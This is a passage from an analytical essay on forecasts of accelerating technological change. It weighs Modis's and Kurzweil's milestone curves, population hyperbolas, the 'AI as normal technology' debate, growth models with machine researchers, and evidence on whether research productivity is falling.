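| 31 | 0.685 | 2018 | 1.5 | 0.0081 | 2146 | 123 |
| 32 | 1.444 | 2020 | 0.7 | 0.0041 | 2270 | 244 |
| 33 | 3.044 | 2021 | 0.3 | 0.0020 | 2515 | 500 |

Although the exponential series of milestones never ends, its gaps add up to a finite time:

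6.5 + 3.1 + 1.5 + 0.7 + 0.3 + … ≈ 12 years

Counting from 2009, infinitely many milestones would have arrived by about 2021. Modis puts the date slightly later, with a new milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change within a year after that.

Exponential growth per milestone is thus hyperbolic growth in calendar time. Suppose each gap is 1/q of the previous one. The time left until the end, T, is then q/(q − 1) times the current gap, and the number of milestones per year is

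1/g = (q/(q − 1))/T

This rate rises to infinity as T falls to zero. For q = 2.1, the numerator is 1.9. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) fitted a curve of this type directly to Modis's dates and found a yearly rate of 2.05 divided by the number of years left until 2029. He faults Kurzweil for calling the pattern exponential, since an exponential curve never reaches infinity.

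But Kurzweil did not forecast from this pattern. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended a similar chart from his book, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" because the chart's time axis was logarithmic. He added that his singularity is not a point of infinity. He thinks the charts show only that major shifts have come faster and faster.

Korotayev also tested a second list, of 20 turning points, which the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled at almost the same time as Modis compiled his. Panov and Modis didn't know of each other's work and had no source in common. Panov's dates fit the same kind of curve, with 1.89 in place of 2.05 and an end date of 2027. In both cases the curve accounts for about 99.9% of the variation.

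That percentage is less impressive than it sounds. The gap after a milestone is part of that milestone's age, so only an ancient milestone can have an enormous gap after it. Because the ages range from billions of years down to a few years, this explains much of why gap and age rise together. The end date depends on a handful of recent milestones, because a shift of 30 years is negligible next to gaps of millions of years. Modis's widening buckets may strengthen the pattern further, since they can merge ancient events millions of years apart while keeping modern events a few decades apart separate.

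Modis raised a more basic objection. Someone told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone will remember either of them in a thousand years. People know more about recent events and societies forget old ones, so a list of turning points will get denser towards the present no matter when someone writes it. Modis thought this would be enough to explain the whole exponential pattern. Panov's list has the same problem, because Panov was also looking back from around 2000.

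Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, answers his own objection by arguing that people are likely to remember the greatest milestones. His fits also depend mostly on the six latest milestones, from the Renaissance onwards, and he thinks that period is too short for anyone to have forgotten something so important. He adds that people immediately recognised the Internet and AI as milestones.

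This deals with forgetting, but people may also overrate whatever is new, in which case we would expect them to recognise new milestones at once. In Modis's latest list, electricity, the telephone, radio, the car and the aeroplane together make one milestone, while AI gets a new one only 28 years after the Internet. If the acceleration is an illusion, Kurzweil has no evidence for it from the milestones, and the peak that Modis describes is not real either.

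### How the two forecasts turned out

Modis noted in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that the milestones the exponential fit predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had not appeared. He later counted five missing milestones in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), and kept 2033 and 2078 as his own forecasts. This is good evidence against extending the exponential fit, but weaker evidence against Kurzweil, who had rejected that way of forecasting in 2006.

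Modis then decided that AI had become a milestone in 2023, ten years earlier than he had forecast. For the 2025 paper he redid the analysis with 128 events since the domestication of fire, which formed 14 milestones. He got 25 of the events from ChatGPT and checked them. The new fit predicts that the next milestone will come between 2050 and 2052 and add less change than AI.

The Internet milestone dates from 1995. The exponential fit put the next milestone 14 years later, and the logistic fit put it 38 years later. If AI counts as that milestone, the actual gap was 28 years, which is closer to the logistic forecast. But no slowdown has appeared yet, and the curve's decline is still only a forecast. The last four gaps in Modis's new list are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so the latest is the shortest. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, still places AI at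 the end of the peak, but he calls the milestone method a heuristic and says it is an open question whether the acceleration will continue.

Modis's theoretical reason for expecting complexity to peak is an analogy with a cup of coffee. The cup is easy to describe when the cream rests on top, hard to describe while the cream swirls, and easy again once everything has mixed. Complexity rises and then falls as disorder grows, and Modis expects society to follow the same course. But the cup is a closed system. Kurzweil insists that evolution is an open one because it keeps drawing new variety from its surroundings, and Modis also describes the world of his milestones as open. The cup is therefore a poor guide to whether society's complexity has peaked.

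Modis's milestone fit also doesn't match the logistic law he defends elsewhere. That law describes growth per year or per hour, but he plots change against the number of the milestone because the dates crowd together too much for a logistic curve in ordinary time. Even a perfect fit to the milestones would therefore not be an example of the law.

### Population growth and its end

World population is a better test because it consists of people, whom one can at least estimate without deciding what counts as important. The hyperbola that von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960 fitted almost two thousand years of estimates. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, presents a model by Korotayev and colleagues that explains why. Let N be the population and T the level of technology, with a, b and c as constants:

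dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

The first equation is logistic, except that the ceiling, bT, rises with technology. In the second, technology improves faster when there are more people to invent things and more existing technology to build on. If the population stays close to its ceiling, then N ≈ bT, and N grows about b times as fast as T:

dN/dt ≈ b × cNT = cN × bT ≈ cN²

Under this hyperbolic law, a limit always constrains the population, as in any logistic process, but people's inventions keep raising that limit. Someone can therefore accept the logistic equation for people crowded onto a given amount of farmland and still expect growth to accelerate over the centuries. The model accounts for more than 99% of the variation in world population from 500 BC to 1962.

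Then the pattern broke down, as families became smaller. Heylighen's explanation is that when life becomes safer, parents do better by investing more in fewer children. The break was hard to see in the total population at first. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway between the 1960 paper and its doomsday, the population was still ahead of the formula. But the formula gives about 27 billion people for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion, and becomes infinite in November 2026, while the population is now only a little over 8 billion. Although the formula fit two millennia of data and had a plausible mechanism, it didn't predict the break, because the equations left out the reason people began to want fewer children.

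Korotayev takes this as a precedent for the milestones. He accepts that change has accelerated hyperbolically for billions of years, but he thinks 2027 and 2029 probably mark an inflection point, after which the pace of change will gradually slow. So one can believe acceleration has been the natural pattern and still reject Kurzweil's forecast.

Modis connects population with innovation more directly. In his fit, the number of people added each year peaked in 1997. His complexity curve peaks about 25 years later, roughly the time a newborn needs to grow up and contribute. He admits that the match does not prove causation.

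Heylighen expects the feedback to continue after the population boom ends. Healthier and better-educated people can each invent more, and new technology in turn improves health and education. Hyperbolic growth may therefore have shifted from the number of people to what he calls human potential. If so, technology should keep growing hyperbolically. He concedes that human potential is difficult to quantify, which matters a good deal because the original model's credibility came from matching population figures.

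He does offer some numbers for technology. A letter carried by courier for a month transmitted about 0.03 bits a second, a nineteenth-century telegraph 3, and the first computer links of the 1960s 300. By the time he wrote, the best optical fibres carried billions. The hundredfold increase over the telegraph took roughly a century, and the next ten-millionfold increase took only about four decades. The courier figure is unfair, since a bag of a thousand letters would have beaten the telegraph tenfold. Such details are far too small to explain the recent jump, but a change in the growth rate of one technology is far from enough to establish a law.

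In Heylighen's account too, each innovation spreads along an S-curve, but new ones appear before earlier ones have finished spreading. Mobile phones and the web arrived at about the same time, and phones spread faster in most countries because they were cheaper and easier to use. He also expects innovations to spread faster as progress speeds up. The result would be many overlapping, ever shorter S-curves on top of a trend that rises faster than any exponential, with fluctuations that look almost random.

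Heylighen lists published dates for the singularity ranging from 2005 to 2062 but puts little weight on any one of them. He thinks they mark the point where extrapolation stops working, because society will have reorganised itself as thoroughly as single cells did when they formed the first multicellular organisms.

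## The charge of exceptionalism and when it is fair

Modis and Kurzweil can each accuse the other of making technology an exception. The charge is easier to judge in an older form, from sociology. In 1978 the sociologists William Catton and Riley Dunlap accused their whole discipline of assuming that people had escaped the limits that apply to other species.

### Exceptional without being exempt

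In *Environmental Sociology: A New Paradigm*, Catton and Dunlap listed beliefs that they thought most sociologists took for granted: humans are unique because they have culture, culture changes much faster than biological traits, and progress can continue without limit because culture accumulates. They called this outlook the Human Exceptionalism Paradigm.

Dunlap, in *Promoting a Paradigm Change* (2008), recalls that 25 years of American growth after the Second World War had made the outlook seem plausible. Sociologists also had a tradition, going back to Émile Durkheim, of explaining social facts by other social facts, and anyone who brought in the physical environment risked being called an environmental determinist. So most sociologists had left ecology out without ever arguing that society was exempt from it.

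In 1979 Catton and Dunlap changed the name to the Human *Exemptionalism* Paradigm. They had meant to deny only that language, science and technology exempt humans from ecological constraints, not that humans are an exceptional species. A bat is exceptional among mammals because it can fly, but it is still subject to gravity.

Someone can believe that technology grows faster than any population, or for longer, without believing that it can grow forever. Kurzweil holds this view, since he accepts that computing has a physical limit. Catton and Dunlap's charge would apply only to someone who expects endless growth.

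### Can knowledge raise the ceiling?

Economists had already given a reason to doubt that natural limits constrain people in the way they constrain deer. In *Scarcity and Growth* (1963), Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse studied US raw material production from 1870 to 1957. They found that the labour and capital needed to produce each unit of output fell for farm products and minerals, though not for timber. If natural limits had been tightening, the amount needed should have risen.

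Robert Solow stated the theory conditionally in a 1974 lecture, *The Economics of Resources or the Resources of Economics*. If other inputs can easily replace natural resources, the world can in effect get along without them. If output per unit of resources cannot rise far above its present level, catastrophe is unavoidable. He thought the limited evidence suggested that a good deal of replacement was possible.

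Other scholars found this complacent. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise and Fall of Ecological Economics*, the philosopher Mark Sagoff describes a meeting in Stockholm in September 1982, where a group set out to reform economics. They saw nature as the foundation of the economy, not just one factor in it. In *Carrying Capacity and Ecological Economics* (1995), Sagoff had set out the mainstream reply that knowledge lets people find new reserves, replace scarce materials with plentiful ones, and get more out of each tonne, so the Earth's carrying capacity for humans depends on what humans know how to do.

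The logistic equation can accommodate this reply, just as it did in the population model by Korotayev and colleagues, where technology raised the ceiling. Suppose that the ceiling M rises at a constant rate g. If g is smaller than r, X settles at the point where it grows exactly as fast as its ceiling:

r(1 − X/M) = g, so X/M = 1 − g/r

If r is 3% a year and g is 1%, X settles at two-thirds of its ceiling, and from then on both grow by 1% a year. X follows the logistic equation at every moment, yet it grows exponentially for as long as the ceiling does. An economist who expects this accepts the growth law and rejects only the assumption that the ceiling is fixed.

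Writers argued again in 2018 over the separate question of whether knowledge can keep raising the ceiling. Ted Nordhaus, a co-founder of the Breakthrough Institute, denied that the Earth has a fixed carrying capacity for people. Planetizen's *Carrying Capacity, Population Growth, and Urban Planning* (2018) quotes his warning that people who view humans as they view insects may end up treating them like insects. Malthus, for example, opposed poor relief, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich argued against food aid for poor countries. In Undark's *Ted Nordhaus Is Wrong*, Richard Heinberg of the Post Carbon Institute replied that Nordhaus "seems to think we are exceptions to the rules". Heinberg pointed to past societies that used up their forests, fisheries or topsoil, with dire consequences.

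Nordhaus's warning is a good reason to be careful with the comparison, but a comparison can be accurate even if it leads to cruel policies. Heinberg's examples show only that knowledge does not always raise the limit in time, not that the limit is fixed. His charge is fair against anyone who assumes a solution will always arrive, but not against someone who says only that limits can move.

Nobody has established the ceiling on human population either. In 1679, the Dutch microscopist Antoni van Leeuwenhoek estimated it at 13.4 billion people. According to *How many people can the Earth support?*, scholars have published at least ninety estimates since then, ranging from less than a billion to more than a billion billion billion, with no trend up or down.

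### AI as a normal technology

In the debate about AI, critics have based the charge on history instead of ecology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI belongs with electricity and the internet, which they call normal even though both transformed society. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter of the same name, they explained that they chose the word "normal" to offer an alternative to the "exceptionalism" of people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.

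Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating the invention of a technology from its diffusion, meaning its adoption by people and organisations. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives large language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as a product built on it. In his example, diffusion begins when individuals use such products to make simple apps, and it continues as people and organisations adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor think each stage has its own speed limits. Releasing a better model does not change a hospital's rules or a country's laws, and air traffic controllers still work with mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious to everyone.

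In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly even if its capabilities keep improving fast. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, some readers took this as support for the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that these readers had misunderstood it, because its argument never relied on AI capabilities ceasing to improve.

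Narayanan and Kapoor argue from the way earlier technologies spread. This is not the extension argument, because they propose no growth law and no ceiling. They also reject the idea that the nature of a technology determines its effects on society. An argument from precedent can be good, but it fails if the new technology differs from the earlier ones in whatever made them spread slowly.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, claims to have found such a difference. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and his colleagues object that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, when the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wants software to predict sepsis has to buy it, install it and train its staff, but a doctor can type a question into a chatbot without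 asking anyone's permission. AI is general enough, and similar enough to a human assistant, to fit into existing work with little preparation.

The two sides cite very different figures for doctors' use of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a survey in which about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Alexander and his colleagues cite one in which 76% had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Because the surveys asked about different uses, we can't tell from them how fast AI is spreading. But the objection is sound in principle, because it identifies a cause of delay and explains why AI might avoid it. It is more convincing for individuals than for laws and large organisations, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect the most persistent delays.

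Alexander and his colleagues also think that AI companies matter most, because these companies can adopt new models quickly and use them to build better ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that improving a model's design does not remove obstacles outside it. But they admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 LessWrong post, gives a more general reply by questioning whether AI should be grouped with electricity at all. It argues that earlier technologies gave people better tools for carrying out their ideas, whereas AI can do some of the thinking. It adds that anyone who consistently reasons from past false alarms could never accept that a change is bigger than all previous ones. This is a fair criticism of using precedent to rule out such a change. It doesn't show that AI is one, since most technologies that people have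 called unprecedented turned out to have plenty of precedents.

The post also argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions rather than AI. That may be true, but Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is about society, which includes its institutions. The post concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the word is wrong if Narayanan and Kapoor's view allows AI to develop gradually over a few decades into something that can replace humans in much of what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that many readers find their thesis almost tautological. If a technology could take over most human work and still count as normal, calling it normal rules out very little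 except rapid development.

### A test for special pleading

Bacteria in a dish all feed on the same sugar, so a colony's growth slows as the sugar runs out. A bacteriologist who insisted that her strain would keep doubling because it has a rare blue colour would be guilty of special pleading. The colour is a real difference, but it has no effect on the supply of sugar.

An engineer in the 1950s might have expected computers to keep improving even though vacuum tubes could hardly get any smaller. A critic might have accused him of ignoring the limits that apply to every technique. He could have answered that transistors do the same job without a vacuum. Because the need for a vacuum was what was slowing growth, the charge would have been unfair. It would have been fair against a colleague who expected the tubes themselves to keep shrinking.

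The engineer's case depends on whether growth can continue somewhere else when it runs out of room, not on computers being machines and bacteria being alive. Biologists can keep a culture growing for decades by regularly moving a few cells into a fresh dish, and a technique with no successor levels off just as a colony confined to one dish does.

Even so, an engineer can answer the charge and still make a wrong forecast. Suppose a colony doubles every hour and fills its dish at noon. If it can spread into three more dishes, it will fill all four by two o'clock. A thousand dishes would last only until about ten in the evening. Similarly, a new technique with a thousand times as much room for growth as the old one allows about ten more doublings, which is 20 years of growth at the two-year pace of Moore's law. The engineer still has to show how far transistors can improve and that they will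 be ready in time. A critic can doubt this without accusing him of exceptionalism.

The test also applies to the claim that AI is different because it can think. That difference might speed up invention if a shortage of good researchers is holding it back. It would do less to speed up a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

### Who bears the burden of proof

People who make the charge usually assume that the other side has to justify its exception. Fisher and Severini (2025) defend a version of this in *Making AI Inevitable*, arguing that "transformationalists", people who expect AI to transform society, have a lot to justify. They say that anyone who thinks human-level AI is on the horizon has to argue that intelligence need not be biological and that we could recognise it in a machine, that history follows much the same process over the long term, and that technology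 will keep progressing exponentially. They add that anyone who calls the outcome inevitable has to be certain of all this.

That demand is fair for people who claim transformation is inevitable, but too strict for those who think it merely likely. As Vinge pointed out in his comment on Modis, progress along an S-curve could produce superhuman AI before levelling off, so the forecast doesn't require endless exponential growth.

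Fisher and Severini also criticize the other side. They accept logistic curves for percentages, but when Modis applies the curve to all of history, they object that the model "assumes what it tries to explain", so he has a burden of proof too.

They also have a practical reason for stressing the burden on transformationalists. Companies and governments that believe powerful AI is inevitable will race to build it first, which makes it more likely to arrive. Alexander and his colleagues also argue from practical consequences but draw the opposite lesson. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extended the curve of infections and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" doubted the worst scenarios, even if they couldn't say exactly why, because most of the world changes slowly most of the time. The growthers were right, and waiting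 for proof would have been harmful.

One case can't show which habit is better in general, and Alexander and his colleagues acknowledge that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing. But the pandemic shows that knowing growth will follow an S-curve may be of little help in predicting the near future. Epidemics are a standard example of logistic growth. Someone who said in early March 2020 that infections must eventually level off would have been correct, but hospitals would still have had to prepare for a surge of patients. The growthers also had more evidence than a trend line, since they knew that each infected person was passing the virus to several others.

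The burden of proof should depend on what a person claims rather than which side they are on. Physics gives good reason to think that computing will level off one day. Claiming that it will level off by 2035, or that it has ten more doublings ahead, requires evidence about the next few years.

### Choosing what to compare technology with

An exception is always an exception to some rule, and the rule depends on which cases people choose for comparison:

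| Compare technology with | Expected pattern | Who seems to be claiming an exception |
|---|---|---|
| A population in a fixed space | Growth slows and levels off | Kurzweil, who expects computing to keep growing exponentially for decades |
| Earlier technologies, such as electricity | Large effects take decades | The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to transform society within years |
| Evolution as a whole, as Kurzweil describes it | Each stage comes faster than the last | Modis, who expects a long slowdown |

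Critics can turn the charge against Narayanan and Kapoor, who first made it. The pair predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that chance limits how well anyone can do these things and that humans are already close to the limit. Writers at the AI Futures Project see no reason why the limit should lie at the human level. They compare this reasoning to learning that the fastest human runs 25 miles an hour and concluding that nothing in the universe can go faster.

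On this question, it is Narayanan and Kapoor who give humans a special place. This is not special pleading, because they offer a reason, but they need evidence that humans are near the limit. For persuasion, the evidence suggests otherwise. *AI is not normal technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, when it could tailor its arguments to the individual, was more persuasive than human opponents in most one-on-one debates. The experiment did not test whether people would act against their own interests, but it makes the human level look like an arbitrary limit.

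People can avoid choosing comparisons arbitrarily by asking what slowed growth in the earlier cases and whether the same thing applies now. Both sides already do this when they discuss how quickly people adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users much sooner than Facebook or Netflix, because both faced obstacles that ChatGPT didn't. A social network is of little use until other people join, and Netflix required a subscription. They make a similar point about the finding that Americans took up generative AI faster than personal computers, since a computer cost far more. The LessWrong critic also rejects the comparison with personal computers and prefers search engines and smartphones, which took years to spread rather than decades.

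## The case that technology grows by different mechanisms

Crowding slows logistic growth, and economists have proposed three reasons why it might not slow technology. People can share an idea without using it up, combine old ideas into new ones, and deliberately search for ways around the limits they face.

### Sharing, combining and searching

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it prevents anyone else's. A loaf of bread is rival, but a recipe is not, because any number of bakers can follow it at once. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of growth on the fact that ideas are nonrival. In his example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive and then makes 100,000 drives a year, or 2 million megabytes of storage. (Romer writes "2 trillion", which is a slip.) With a second factory and workforce, the firm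 makes twice as much storage without needing a second design. If it also doubles the design time and gets a 30-megabyte drive, it makes 6 million megabytes, so doubling every input triples the output.

Unlike a design, a skill is rival. Teaching a second person to add takes as much work as teaching the first, and the skill disappears when its owner dies. A design outlives its designer, so a society can keep accumulating designs even if its population never grows. This difference removes only one kind of crowding, because making the drives still requires factories, workers and metal, all of which are rival. Knowing that everyone can share a design also doesn't help us predict how hard the next one will be to find.

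New ideas can also become ingredients of further ideas. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modelled invention on the work of plant breeders, who cross existing varieties to get better ones. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates his model with a stock of 100 ideas, which form 4,950 different pairs. If 1% of the pairs are useful, inventors gain 49 new ideas, and these form thousands of untried pairs with each other and with the old ones. Carrying on in the same way, and always rounding down, gives:

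| Round | Ideas in stock | Untested pairs |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 |
| 6 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 |

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a similar model to explain the Industrial Revolution. They argue that people have combined and modified goods in the same way for at least 200,000 years, and that this process was certain to produce a long period of slow change followed by a sudden takeoff.

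But income per head in rich countries has grown at a fairly steady rate for the past century, so something must be limiting the explosion. Weitzman argues that the limit is the cost of turning possible ideas into usable ones. Suppose each test of a pair costs $1 million. The American economy, worth $21 trillion in 2020, could pay for at most 21 million tests a year, easily enough for the 1.6 million of round 5 but not the 153 million of round 6. From then on, progress depends on how fast the research budget grows, and extra possibilities make no difference. If a constant share of tests succeeds and each success adds to income, income eventually grows exponentially.

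In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2021), the economist Charles Jones derives steady growth without a budget limit by assuming that combinations of ideas vary in quality and that excellent ones are extremely rare. If quality follows a bell curve centred on zero, an inventor whose best technology scores 1 has to try about six combinations to beat it, and one whose best scores 5 has to try more than 3 million. The search gets explosively harder, but the supply of combinations grows so fast that the two effects roughly cancel out. This works only if inventors can dismiss bad combinations using almost no time or resources, because just 266 ideas can form about as many combinations, of all sizes, as there are atoms in the observable universe, too many for people or machines to check one by one.

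Recombination is therefore a good reason to doubt that inventors will run out of possibilities, though it doesn't give much reason to expect explosive growth. It also isn't unique to technology, since sexual reproduction combines genes in the wild, much as Weitzman's plant breeders do on purpose. In this respect technology is more like evolution than like a growing population of similar rabbits, which favours Kurzweil's comparison over Modis's.

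Unlike evolution, however, people can choose which combinations to try, and they often work on whatever is slowing them down. Romer assumes that much invention is deliberate, because firms expect to profit from it. A shortage increases the reward for overcoming it, so reaching a limit may prompt the research that raises it. Freethink's *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"* takes this idea furthest, arguing that natural resources are products of knowledge and do not limit growth.

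But a reward doesn't guarantee a solution. In *To Infinity and Beyond! Anthropocentric Stories of Innovation and Growth*, Naudé (2026) accuses mainstream growth theory of "human exceptionalism" and objects to its assumption that one resource can readily replace another. Like Heinberg's charge against Nordhaus, this criticism is fair only to those who assume that a replacement will always be found.

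### The research equation

Many economists describe the growth of technology with a single equation. Let A be the level of technology and L the amount of research effort, such as the number of researchers:

dA/dt = c L^a A^b

Here c is a constant. The exponent a describes how much additional researchers help. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if a is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent b describes how existing technology affects further progress. Better tools and more ideas to combine raise b, while running out of easy discoveries lowers it.

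Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = c L^a A^(b−1)

With research effort fixed, the equation has the same form as the one Sandberg discusses, with b as the exponent. The new case is b below 1, where b − 1 is negative and the growth rate falls as technology improves. Starting from A = 1 and an initial growth rate g, the solutions are:

| Value of b | Technology after t years | Behaviour |
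|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | (1 + (1 − b)gt)^(1/(1 − b)) | Slows, but passes every level eventually |
| Equal to 1 | e^(gt) | Exponential |
| Above 1 | (1 − (b − 1)gt)^(−1/(b − 1)) | Infinite after 1/((b − 1)g) years |

Romer used b = 1, partly because it was mathematically convenient and partly because he saw no recent evidence that research opportunities were running out. But he conceded that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result" of his model, and that theory alone could not show whether opportunities would run out. Steady growth also requires b to be exactly 1, since growth slows if b is slightly lower and explodes if it is slightly higher.

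Growth can still be exponential with b below 1 if research effort keeps rising. When L grows at a rate n, technology's growth rate settles at an/(1 − b), where the additional researchers exactly offset the greater difficulty. In *What if we could automate invention?*, the economist Matt Clancy imagines a world where everyone invents full time, the population doubles every century, and each step of progress takes twice as many inventor-years as the last. Civilisation then advances one step every century. If the population stopped growing, each step would take twice as long as the one before.

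None of these curves is logistic. When b is below 1, the percentage growth rate keeps falling, but technology never levels off. Getting a logistic curve requires holding L fixed, setting b to 1 and multiplying the growth rate by (1 − A/M), which adds the ceiling M as an assumption.

### When machines do the research

Research effort need not depend on the number of people. Suppose machines do all the research and that better technology supplies proportionately more of it, so that L = mA for some constant m. The equation becomes

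dA/dt = c m^a A^(a+b)

The exponent on A is now a + b, so growth is explosive if a + b is greater than 1. A value of b that leads to slowing growth with human researchers can lead to explosive growth with machines.

For example, let b be 0.5 and let technology start at 1, growing by 2% a year. The table compares a fixed research effort with machine research at three values of a:

| Year | Fixed effort | Machines, a = 0.25 | Machines, a = 0.5 | Machines, a = 1 |
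|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 75 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 90 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 100 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 200 | 9.0 | 16 | 55 | |

With fixed effort, growth halves to 1% a year by year 100. Machine researchers who mostly duplicate each other's work (a = 0.25) slow this decline but don't stop it. At a = 0.5, the two exponents add up to 1 and growth is exponential. At a = 1, technology becomes infinite in year 100. But the four columns are still close together after 25 years, so even a long record of progress might not be enough to tell which case applies.

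### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to measure diminishing returns. It defines research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. This falls almost everywhere in their data, whereas in Romer's model it stays constant because the same number of researchers always produces the same percentage growth. Keeping up Moore's law, for example, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

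In the 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues report how quickly research productivity declined in several areas:

| Area | Average decline per year |
|---|---:|
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 6.8% |
| Crop yields | about 5% |
| Deaths from cancer and heart disease | about 5% |
| Individual US firms | about 10% |
| The US economy since the 1930s | 5.1% |

Research productivity for the whole economy fell by a factor of 41, while research effort rose by a factor of 23. New fields, such as electricity after steam and later semiconductors, could keep overall progress going even as research within each field became less productive. But if new fields had fully offset those declines, productivity for the whole economy would have held steady.

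These results are strong evidence that b is below 1, but they don't rule out an explosion once machines do the research. Chip research rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, while chip density doubled between 21 and 22 times, so research effort rose about 14% per doubling. If machines did all the research, and each doubling of density raised their combined research effort by more than 14%, every doubling would come sooner than the last. In the research equation, a 14% rise per doubling corresponds to a b of about 0.8 when a is 1.

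The economy as a whole is a much harder case. Research effort grew by 4.3% a year. If technology improved by 1.5% a year, it doubled about every 46 years, while research effort rose roughly sevenfold. If machines did the research and their effort only doubled each time technology doubled, it would fall far short of the sevenfold increase that steady growth requires.

The exponent b combines two opposing effects. In Clancy's (2018) model, from *Inventing by combining pre-existing technologies*, inventors use up the best ideas but also learn which technologies work together, which makes new combinations feasible. Clancy tested the model on 10,000 sets of three technologies, using more than 80 years of US patents, and found patterns consistent with both effects. A field can therefore become more productive for a while before good ideas run low.

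Newer evidence challenges the idea that research is getting less productive. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* describes an April 2025 paper in which Teresa Fort and colleagues counted patents instead of inferring the number of ideas from growth. The average firm's estimated ratio of patents to research spending has risen by 50% since 1977, though the data vary too much to be sure of an increase. Firms also produce three times as many breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, per dollar of research spending. According to the article, growth is slow because less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones.

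Both findings could be true. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, and they admit that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. If each patent now adds a smaller percentage to productivity, firms can produce as many patents per dollar as ever while steady growth takes more and more researchers. Markets also probably don't explain the figures on Moore's law, because chip density reflects what manufacturers build, and they had strong reasons to adopt improvements quickly. The patent evidence therefore casts more doubt on the estimate for the whole economy than on the one for chips.

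### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who predict an explosion in machine intelligence have not done enough to justify their growth assumptions. He thinks such an explosion would be extraordinary enough to need strong evidence and that several obstacles make it less likely, though he does not claim it is impossible.

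One obstacle is falling research productivity. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easy fish are caught first, and the rest are harder for any angler to catch, human or machine. He grants that AI may cope better than people with a large body of knowledge, but he doesn't expect this to restore the supply of easy discoveries.

Progress can also stall at a bottleneck. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes almost instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole runs at most ten times faster. Better AI could depend on mines, power stations and chip factories that nobody can build much faster. In the research equation, L would then grow more slowly than A, and the growth in the table's explosive column would flatten.

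Thorstad also worries that intelligence may grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

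Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale of measurement. Every 400 points of chess rating multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad also wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure on which performance grew exponentially, but METR's time horizon, published a year later, is a candidate. It measures the length of tasks rather than intelligence itself, so it doesn't settle the question, and neither do Thorstad's linear gains while intelligence lacks an agreed unit.

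He then examines two arguments for an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His main evidence is that Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more capable than an average person, designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the earliest days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. An explosion would require the relationship to hold through many rounds of improvement.

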